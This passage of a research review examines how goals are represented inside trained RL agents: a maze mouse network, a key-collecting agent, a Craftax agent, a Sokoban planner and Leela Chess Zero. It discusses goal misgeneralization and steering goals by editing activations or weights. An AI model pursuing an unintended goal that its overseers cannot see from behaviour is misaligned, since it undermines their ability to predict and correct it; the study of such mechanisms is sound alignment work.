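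Belrose and Pope say in a footnote that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour also changes in some possible scenario. That may be true, but an overseer sees only a few of those scenarios. Two couriers trained in the building with the top-row parcels could behave identically there and differently once a parcel was addressed to the bottom row. If their mechanisms differ in a way that an inspector can find beforehand, describing their goals does more than summarise the behaviour observed so far.

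### Cheese or corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network to study *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The network controls a mouse that looks for cheese. The network receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one path joins any two squares.

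During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes headed for the top-right corner, and in a few mazes did neither.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a paper that grew out of the earlier report, tried to predict which it would do. They took 5,239 mazes with the cheese outside the training region and a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese parts from the path to the corner. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was correct 71.4% of the time. A statistical model with three features of the maze was correct 82.4% of the time:

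- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. Shard theory would predict this, because all the cheese the network found in training was near that corner.

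The effect of the third feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, is more surprising, because an agent that wanted to reach cheese quickly would count steps and ignore how close the cheese looked on the other side of a wall. Mini and colleagues think the mouse is drawn to cheese that looks near, but they are less sure of this than of the effect of steps. Dropping either feature lowers the accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also tested 13 networks, including this one, trained with cheese regions of different sizes. More steps and a greater distance from the corner discouraged the mouse in all 13, but the straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

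The behaviour alone does not prove that the network has two goals. A single reward function could give points for both cheese and corner, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem some reward function must fit the behaviour. But the result is evidence against a common view of training, in which training selects a goal that earns the highest reward and only chance or simplicity decides between goals that do equally well. Going to the corner did not earn the highest reward, because the cheese could be on any free square in the block of 25 and a mouse that stopped at the corner would often have missed it. A member of the team made this argument in the discussion below the report, though another commenter doubted that anyone held the view so strictly.

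"It wants cheese" is a very short description, and it correctly predicts the mouse's choice in 71.4% of these mazes. Adding three distances and their weights removes a little over a third of the errors, and the description still fits on one line. But it predicts only one choice per maze, not the mouse's individual moves.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for anything inside the network that corresponds to its tendency to head towards the cheese. They examined its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a picture. About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16. Each grid is called a *channel*, and each position in it corresponds roughly to a region of the maze.

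The researchers looked through all 128 channels while moving the cheese around. In 11 of them, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese. This was only a correlation, so they tested whether the rest of the network used the information. They recorded the values in the 11 channels while the network ran on one maze, then wrote them into the same channels while it ran on another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

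Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice largely by carrying information about the cheese's position, but they seem to carry some other information too.

A second measurement gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random.

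| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters only for the cheese channels, as expected. But replacing these channels has a larger effect than replacing ordinary ones even when the cheese has not moved. Mini and colleagues suggest that they had picked unusually influential channels. They also note that the average could reflect either many trivial changes or a few changes at the squares where the mouse has to choose.

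### Redirecting the mouse

*Steering* means changing a network's behaviour by editing its activations or weights without retraining it. Mini and colleagues set one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5, in channel 55, one of the cheese channels. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position, although some parts were much harder to steer it to than others.

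To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese from each maze and targeted every square in turn. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves from the start, which makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

These values are less impressive than they may look. If a ten-move path has a value of 0.647, the mouse has a 1.3% chance of walking it without a wrong move or pause. At 0.695, the chance is 2.6%. The measure is strict, because a mouse that pauses once and then reaches the target counts as a failure.

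Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, most likely because other parts of the network also detect the cheese. After an edit to 11 channels, those parts still represent the target square as having no cheese, whereas real cheese changes all of them. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network represents its target redundantly and that they did not find every circuit involved.

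Steering also became less reliable the further the target was from the path between the bottom-left start and the top-right corner. Before the team measured this, one member guessed in the discussion of the earlier report that steering would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

The researchers also tried to change how strongly the mouse sought cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it, and called the result the *cheese vector*. When they subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

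Subtracting the vector seems mainly to have kept the rest of the network from detecting the cheese. In many mazes, though not all, it had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly, which it should have done if the vector measured the strength of that goal.

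A similar vector for the corner came from comparing each maze with a version whose open squares reached further towards the top right. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the pull. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector strengthened the pull of the corner and weakened that of the cheese, which suggests that the two goals depend on partly separate mechanisms.

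### A belief about the cheese or a motive to reach it

A commenter on the earlier report asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation. The channel changes when the cheese moves, as the agent's belief about the cheese's location should. On this reading, editing the channel gives the agent a false belief about where the cheese is without changing how much it wants cheese.

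Suppose the courier robot's goal is to reach its charger, wherever that is. If someone edits its floor plan to move the charger from room 57 to room 12, the robot will go to room 12. Its goal is still to reach the charger, so the edit would not help someone who wanted the robot to deliver parcels.

One reason a member of the team gave for keeping the word "motivation" was that several channels carry the position of the cheese but seem to start different computations, each making the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. If the channels held only a belief, one would expect the rest of the network to use them all in the same way.

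Another reply was that any motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations. On this view, the cheese drive is whatever part of the network pulls the mouse towards a target that normally matches the cheese's position. A channel that supplies the target belongs to that part, even if it only records a position.

The commenter agreed that motives must reduce to simpler operations but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. One can predict which movement a false belief will produce in a mouse in a maze, but nobody could work out which false beliefs would make an agent with complicated plans put all the red balls in a blue basket. The commenter thought that other parts of an agent might allow such control, and would reserve the word "values" for those parts. The team member agreed that redirecting an advanced AI by editing its beliefs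 was not very practical, and was more interested in how training forms drives.

The evidence about the maze network favours the commenter's reading of channel 55. The channel follows the cheese, the edit acts like real cheese but more weakly, and subtracting the cheese vector usually works like removing the cheese. None of the edits made the mouse avoid cheese or seek another kind of object. The finding about channel 42 suggests that the drive has several parts, but not that any of them could hold a new goal.

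### Directions in the last layers

Closer to the output, the network's activations represent movement. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. It compares two mazes that differ by one wall, which determines whether the path to the cheese leads up or right. Channel 121 responded strongly when the path led up.

When the cheese was in its training region, a high total in this channel meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the total was high and it had to choose, but up usually led to the corner. The author then put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, where a signal to go up would usually be harmful. With the channel set to zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from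 40%.

The author hypothesises that many such components each push for a direction, some in response to the path to the cheese and others in response to the path to the corner. The final layers add up the pushes, and the network follows the stronger total. If so, someone who examined only channel 121 could not identify a goal from it, because "up towards the cheese" and "up towards the corner" were nearly always the same instruction in training and the channel does not separate them.

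### Keys in a fixed order

The maze has one kind of target, so it can't show how a network chooses between several. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied this with a game in which an agent collects up to three keys, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The order is always blue, green, red, gem. The network has five convolutional layers, making it simpler than the maze network, and it plays almost perfectly.

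The author first ran the agent through a T-shaped maze and recorded what the activations would have been at each step with a different object at the end of one arm. The same channels rose and fell together whatever the object was, though the overall level of activation was higher for some objects than for others. In two of the layers, the average correlations between the activation patterns for different objects were 0.96 and 0.93. If the network had a separate set of channels for each target, different channels should have responded to each object.

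The author then built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one object in each arm. The agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, even though it could have gone straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it go for the green key instead 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key, but only 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around, although at the most extreme values it more often collected nothing.

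The switch from blue to green probably happens because the level of the activations follows the progress of the game. Strongly negative values cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When it picks up an object, the values around that object rise almost to zero. In one game, the average in one channel rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end. Raising all the values therefore makes the activations resemble a later stage, when the agent has already taken the blue key and should go for the green one. The success with the red key does not fit this explanation, because the red key comes last but the author had to lower the values to get the agent to reach it.

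The objection about belief and motive applies here too. If someone persuades a courier that it has already made the first delivery on its list, it will go to the second address, even though the list hasn't changed. Similarly, the offset seems to change only the agent's place in a fixed sequence.

In another test, the author set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent then went to the fourth arm every time, although no wall blocked the others. It avoided the zeroed arms whatever objects they contained, so the edit applied to places rather than kinds of object. Someone could use the same edit to send the agent to a chosen place by making everywhere else look finished.

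The author warns that some edits pushed activations to values the network rarely or never computes in normal play. In a further experiment, the author edited a single position in a single channel to attract the agent, and most of the successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the normal range. Such edits show that the weights can respond differently to different values, but not that this mechanism sets the agent's target in an ordinary game. The uniform offset has the same weakness, since it may work through a route the network does not normally use. Zero is a normal value, so the test with the zeroed arms is better evidence about how the network works.

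The right offset was also hard to predict. For the red key, adding 0.3 worked best in an earlier layer, the opposite direction from the last layer. Steering to the gem worked best in the first layer, where it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 3% in the last. The thesis covers one game and mostly one saved version of one network, so nobody knows how common this arrangement is.

### Swapping weights

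A goal might also be built into a network's weights without ever appearing as an activation. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* (2025) reports an attempt, inspired by Wentworth's proposal, to redirect a five-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and many of its tasks require it to complete others first. The author hoped that these prerequisites had taught the agent to plan for different goals.

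The author trained *probes*, small models that read information from a network's activations, to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes that used only what the agent could see. The activations therefore gave no sign of a goal beyond what was already obvious from the situation. Steering the agent along the directions the probes had found did not change what it pursued.

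The same check would be useful for the key-collecting network. A probe could read the next target from one of the network's layers with 99.3% accuracy. But the order of the keys is fixed, so the objects left in the maze already determine the next target.

Editing the weights of the Craftax agent worked better. The author retrained copies of it on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows or only for making torches, while penalising large changes to the weights. The author then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent, which did as well at the new task as the retrained copy. Between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights were enough. When the author copied in the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

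Each of these small sets of weights belongs to one task, and the author had to retrain the agent for 50 million steps to find it, so the sets are weaker evidence for goal slots than they first appear. The new tasks were also things the agent had reason to do in the ordinary game. The author found no sign of a general planner that could serve an arbitrary goal, and suspects that the edits strengthen existing reflexes, so that the agent goes for coal more eagerly when it sees it.

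### How far the networks divide

The clearest division in the maze network is between the position of its target and the machinery for getting there. Researchers can change this position halfway through the network, and later layers will often compute a route to the new one. But this edit can only replace one position with another, and no one has found a separate part of the network that encodes the preference for cheese or the pull towards the corner.

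Some attempts to redirect the mouse fail because the edits are incomplete. Real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than an edit to the 11 channels does, and researchers could presumably narrow this gap by finding the remaining circuits. These failures are evidence that the network stores its target in many places, not that it lacks a separable target.

In mazes with a choice, the mouse also left real cheese behind more than a quarter of the time, so an edit that imitated cheese perfectly would presumably fail about as often. The cause of these failures lies in the rest of the network. The corner drive may outweigh the cheese drive, or the network may have learned to navigate mostly towards the top right and be worse at finding other places. The second possibility resembles Shah's worry about redirected search, that the heuristics would still favour the old goal after an editor had changed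 the target. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The key-collecting network can still navigate after an edit changes its target, so selecting a target and navigating to it are at least partly separate. However, the edits can only select from a short list of targets that the network learned in training, and they were found by trial and error. In the Craftax agent, researchers found separable weights for particular tasks but no shared planner.

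Shard theory fits the maze network well, because the history of rewards helps to predict which drive will determine the mouse's behaviour, and the drives respond to separate edits. Goal reductionism fits less well if it means that nothing inside a network corresponds to a goal, because researchers found activations that encode a target and changed the mouse's destination by editing them. Belrose and Pope could reply that these activations are just more heuristics, which people choose to call a goal, and that no experiment found the general goal slot whose inefficiency they emphasised.

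None of these agents really needed such a slot. The mouse always looked for the same thing, and the keys always came in the same order. Craftax has more varied tasks, but it rewarded the agent for the same list of achievements in every game. The mazes also had only one route to each square, so the mouse never had to compare routes to the same place. A network would gain more from developing a planner if it had to work out a long sequence of moves before acting and one wrong move could ruin its chances.

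## A Sokoban network that plans its moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level impossible to finish. A planner is therefore more useful to a network trained on Sokoban than to the maze network. When boards can be any size, the game is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class that Merlin's problem came from.

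### A network without a built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it a search procedure or a model of how boxes move. Its input is a picture of a 10-by-10 board with four boxes and four targets, and its output is a move. The network earns ten points for finishing a level and one for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses a point for pushing a box off a target, and a small amount for every step.

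The network has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and every channel has one value for each square of the board. It is *recurrent*, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times with the same weights.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from few examples and do better with more time to think. Their network solved 99% of new levels like those it had trained on. It had trained on boards with four boxes, and lost only 3.5% of its performance on boards with seven. When they made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels.

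In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy with 1,285,125 parameters and found that it often uses extra moves to gain time for planning. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses a tenth of a point with each step. Making it wait six steps before its first move removed about 75% of these early circles. Someone who saw only the moves might think the circling was a mistake or one of the agent's goals.

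### Reading and changing the plan

Behaviour like this could still come from a large collection of heuristics. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside another network of the same design. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether a box will leave it later in the level and in which direction. They trained a second to predict whether the agent will step onto the square and from which side. Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer holds for that square.

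The probes did far better than similar ones given only the picture of the board. So this network, unlike the Craftax agent, gave clear signs of having computed something about its future moves. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to do the same thing. They edited the activations to mark the short way as unused and to point the agent, or a box, towards the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then finished the level the long way. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, and edits to a box's path in 56% to 81%. Edits of the same size in random directions usually had a success rate of about 30%.

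Bush and colleagues also watched the routes form. Routes grew forward from boxes or backward from targets, and several could grow at once. In one set of levels, a tempting first push blocked a corridor that the agent needed later. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three extra thinking steps to do the same, as would be expected if a route has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first push. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) has since turned these findings into a checklist for planning in trained agents.

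### How a path grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights of the 2024 network. They did not need probes, because individual channels already hold the plan. In a *path channel* for "right", for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will be pushed right. Other path channels do the same for the agent's own steps, and some combine several directions.

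The network builds paths with *kernels*, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position. Suppose a box stands on the first square of a corridor and a target lies on the seventh, to its right. The box has to be pushed right from squares one to six. In simplified form, the network proceeds like this:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture put a positive value on square one, where the box is, and on square six, next to the target.
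2. One extension kernel copies positive values a square to the right and another copies them a square to the left. Squares two and five become positive, then squares three and four, and the two halves meet.
3. Signals from the box, the target and any walls add negative values that stop the path from growing past its ends.

Weaker kernels copy values from the channel for one direction to the channel for another, which lets a path turn a corner. Since the kernels that extend a path straight ahead are stronger, paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

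The same kernels remove dead ends. On one 20-by-20 level, a path growing back from the target went up a passage, turned and hit a wall. The network put a strong negative value there, and the extension kernels carried it back along the path. This weakened the first choice at the junction, and a different branch grew until it met the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

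When a box has two possible routes, the network has to pick one. In the winner-takes-all step, kernels between the channels for different directions make each direction suppress the others on the same square, so a slightly stronger route soon eliminates the weaker one. On a level with two equally good routes, deleting the kernels between "down" and "right" left both routes active.

Two boxes may also need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later move in separate long-term channels, which the winner-takes-all step does not affect, and copies it to a short-term channel once the first box has gone.

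### Tests of the path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels and the other 37 as something else. To test this classification, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves, leaving only what the network could recompute immediately from the picture. The table shows how much this reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved.

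| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row shows that the difference is not just due to the number of channels. But the test only measures the effect of erasing a channel's memory. Eight of the 37 other channels mainly mark objects such as targets, which appear in the network's input at every step, so erasing these channels' memory does little harm even if the network depends on the channels. In a separate check, disabling one channel that marks targets and boxes changed what happened on 18 of 20 levels.

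The researchers also edited channels directly to see whether they could make the agent take a different action.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes and agent | 88.1% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| Box moves, through the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
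| Agent moves, through the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The first two scores are the least informative because those channels hold the move the network is about to output. The agent's path channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

Understanding the kernels also let the researchers improve the planner. On boards much larger than those in training, the values in the path channels faded before the two halves of a long path could meet. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by a constant made paths reach further, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level it had failed before. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but according to its appendix, 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

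The network's final layers accept only 10-by-10 boards, so to run it on boards of this size, the researchers had to replace those layers with a small probe that reads the next move. Neither change affected what the agent was trying to do. This is some evidence that the planner is separate from the goal, since someone editing the network could strengthen the planner without changing the goal.

An automated version of the analysis found similar path channels and extension kernels in four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The algorithm is therefore not unique to one training run, though a network with a different design might learn a different algorithm.

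### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. When Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term, they could only argue that training might produce such systems. Their definition requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective.

The network comes close to meeting the first requirement. It grows several partial routes, drops those that hit obstacles and lets the rest compete. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because they could not find a value attached to each complete plan. The later work found a more local process, in which alternative moves compete on each square and no part of the network needs to score a whole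 plan. Wentworth's broader definition of search fits this process better.

The second requirement is harder to assess. The researchers point to a "learned value function" in the path channels as the objective. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones, both spread along paths, and the network picks the stronger move. But a value function depends on more than the goal, so finding one doesn't amount to finding the goal. The network represents the locations of the targets explicitly, while the rule that boxes belong on them is implicit in the kernels that start paths there.

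The network is therefore a good example of learned planning towards an outcome. Whether it counts as a mesa-optimizer depends on whether marking the targets and growing paths from them amounts to representing an objective. The network provides more definite evidence on whether a network's own goal can differ from the training measure, which is what Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know.

### The missing step penalty

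Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels do not reflect a route's length, even though training deducted a tenth of a point for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because paths grow by about one square each time the network applies a kernel. The shorter path is normally finished first, and the winner-takes-all step then eliminates the longer one.

They tested this on a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7. Before the agent moved, they wrote most of both routes into the network's activations, leaving two squares on each for the network to fill in. Both routes then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher value because of how the straight kernels had extended it, and the agent took it. When they left three squares empty on the long route and two on the short one, the agent took the short route.

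Bush and colleagues observed behaviour that fits this explanation. When they removed a wall partway through a level, opening a shorter route for a box, the network sometimes changed its plan and sometimes kept the old one. They suggest that it may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for others. If the planner took the number of steps into account, it would have had a reason to switch every time.

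The network has a second output, which estimates the total reward still to come and so has to account for the step penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the squares on the planned paths. Training uses the estimate to adjust the weights, but the agent does not use it to choose moves. Nobody has found that the penalty affects the plan itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that ordinary play could never settle whether the agent's goal includes a cost for each step. Its short routes could come from a goal with that cost and a planner that takes it into account, or from a goal involving only boxes and targets and a planner that happens to find short routes first. The experiment with the half-written paths favours the second explanation, because it changed the planner's starting point without changing the lengths of the routes.

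The courier robot from the first section has the same property. Its reward includes no penalty for walking, but its labelling procedure still leads it along a shortest route. An inspector who read "57" in the goal slot would correctly identify the goal but would not learn that the robot avoids detours.

This omission is harmless in Sokoban. It would matter more if an overseer relied on the written goal to show everything an agent tends to prefer, or if an editor wanted the agent to take different routes. If the goal included a penalty for each step, the editor could raise the penalty for squares near a fragile shelf. This network has no such number, so the editor would have to slow the growth of paths near the shelf.

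### Replacing the goal

"Push every box onto a target" is a short and fairly accurate statement of the network's goal. It also predicts what the network does far outside training. Bush and colleagues showed it boards with no agent, so no move could have any effect. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although on some of these boards the plan later disappeared for reasons they could not explain.

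Part of this goal is easy to replace. The targets enter the network as coloured squares in the picture, and it plans for whichever squares have that colour. An area of 8 by 8 squares has 635,376 possible sets of four targets, so specifying one takes about 20 bits. Walls and corners rule out many of these sets, but the network still accepts many destinations as input. In this narrow sense it is a retargetable search, and a far more reliable one than the maze network.

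The rest of the goal is in the weights. Suppose an editor wanted the agent to push the boxes away from the targets, or to line them up along a wall. The extension kernels could probably stay, since they mostly describe how a box moves. The editor would have to change the kernels that start paths at targets, the signals that stop paths there, and whatever decides which box goes to which target. Nobody has fully explained that last part. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say when the network switches from one box to another, and report that moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

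That gap matters for Wentworth's hope of redirecting only the outermost call to a search. The network plans several routes from boxes to targets in parallel, and each looks like a small search. No one has found a part of the network that directs these searches and keeps track of the whole level. Taufeeque and colleagues found one level on which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target. Bush and colleagues saw their network start with such a conflict on other levels and then resolve it, so some coordination does take place.

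None of these studies tried to give the network a new kind of goal. The closest attempt was in the 2024 paper, where Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the network's activations which target would receive a box next, then edited the activations to change that target. The edit worked in 4.6% of cases on average, and in only 13.2% even when they counted a case as a success if any of several possible edits worked.

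This does not show that the target can't be changed from inside the network. The probe was not very accurate, and the researchers suspect that their edits failed partly because they changed only one square and left contradictory information on the others. The network also feeds the picture into every layer each time it runs, so the real targets would keep restarting the old paths. The edits to the maze network had a similar weakness, since other circuits could still detect the real cheese.

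A better test would hide one target from the kernels that read the picture and write a target's signals onto a second square, in every channel that normally carries them. If the agent then pushed a box to that second square as skilfully as before, the network would have something close to a goal slot for destinations. But the slot would specify only which squares are destinations, and the preference for short routes would remain in the planner.

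### The length of the explanation

The network's 1,285,125 parameters take up about 5.1 million bytes at the usual four bytes each. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a human account of the network, is about 108,000 characters long including references and appendices, which makes it nearly 50 times shorter than the weights. Describing the basic algorithm takes only a few paragraphs, and stating the goal takes one line.

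The parameter count makes the network look more complicated than it is. About 800,000 of the parameters are in the final layers that turn the plan into a move. The probe that replaced them for large boards has 135 parameters and picks the same move as they do 77.9% of the time. Many of the remaining weights are near-copies of a few patterns, because the network needs versions of the same kernels for each direction and layer.

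However, the human account is incomplete. It leaves 21 channels unlabelled, and many individual kernels only roughly match the ideal pattern. To replace the weights, it would have to work as a program that chooses the same moves, but it leaves too much unspecified to do so.

A short program can play Sokoban well. Taufeeque and colleagues found optimal solutions for comparison using A* with a simple heuristic, the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. Such a program might fit on a page or two, but it took up to 15 minutes to solve a single level. The network has to choose each move after nine layers of computation, and the number of extra thinking steps it needed for a level had little to do with how many positions A* had to examine. Much of the network's extra length probably comes from the need for speed, as one would expect from Vendrov's argument about fixed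 budgets. Even so, training within that budget produced a compact method for growing paths, whereas Vendrov had expected a loose collection of heuristics.

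## Leela Chess Zero's network playing without external search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine built around a large neural network. It normally combines the network with a tree search, but the network plays well on its own, choosing each move after a single pass through its layers. Like the Sokoban network, it partly works out future moves internally. It sometimes computes a winning move but plays a different one.

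### Two outputs trained on search

The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board in parallel through 15 layers. Each square has its own set of activations, and each layer has *attention heads* that copy information from one square to another.

The network has two outputs. The *policy output* assigns a probability to every legal move. The *value output* estimates the chances that the player to move will win, draw or lose.

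The full engine uses both outputs to explore a tree of possible continuations. From each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the move's probability from the policy output, N is the number of visits to all moves from the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c sets how much the policy output counts. The search therefore starts with moves the policy output favours and shifts towards moves that turn out well. In the end, the engine plays the move it has visited most.

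Leela trains on games it plays against itself using this search. The policy output learns to predict each move's share of the search's visits, and the value output learns to predict the result of the game. The search might visit several hundred positions before a move, so a network that predicts those shares in one pass has compressed some of the search into its fixed weights.

The network plays quite well without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report a Lichess rating above 2,600. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured lower ratings for the same network, between 2,099 and 2,306 depending on the time limit, but their version played only against other bots and chose its first five moves partly at random.

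### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues gave the first evidence that Leela's network represents future moves, although a network could reach this strength by only recognising patterns on the current board. They collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker network does not. Each has a single winning line of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

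The researchers changed each position slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked but the weaker network's choice was hardly affected. They then ran the network on the original position while replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If this lowered the network's probability for the winning move, its output had depended on information stored at that square in that layer.

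The square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, mattered far more than most others. Overwriting it in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle gave an average reduction of 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

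One attention head often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Blocking this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

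These tests followed one line of play in puzzles chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show that the network compares different lines or looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. The fifth move also affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, and probes could still detect the seventh, though only weakly.

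Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it weighs the consequences of both. However, the attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in other puzzles. The network seems to have several mechanisms for different kinds of position, and Cruz could not determine whether they amount to planning or to sophisticated pattern matching.

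Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found further evidence that Leela evaluates moves in parallel. They broke down the computation of a newer Leela network into many small features and identified the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network was confident. The network therefore seems to evaluate each move largely separately.

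### Winning moves that disappear

Even if look-ahead finds the best move, the network may not play it. Sandmann and colleagues investigated this by reading out a choice of move after every layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps that the activations would normally pass through, and fed the result into the policy output. In a tournament between the resulting players, the one read out after the first layer was rated 609, compared with 1,117 after 12 layers, 1,670 after 14 and 2,268 after all 15.

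Although the earlier players are much weaker, they sometimes choose a winning move that the complete network rejects. In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probability of this move and of the move the complete network plays instead, a quiet queen retreat to c8.

| After layer | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
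| 8 | 53.3% | 0.02% |
| 13 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 14 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 15 (the actual output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 of them, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the complete network to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move.

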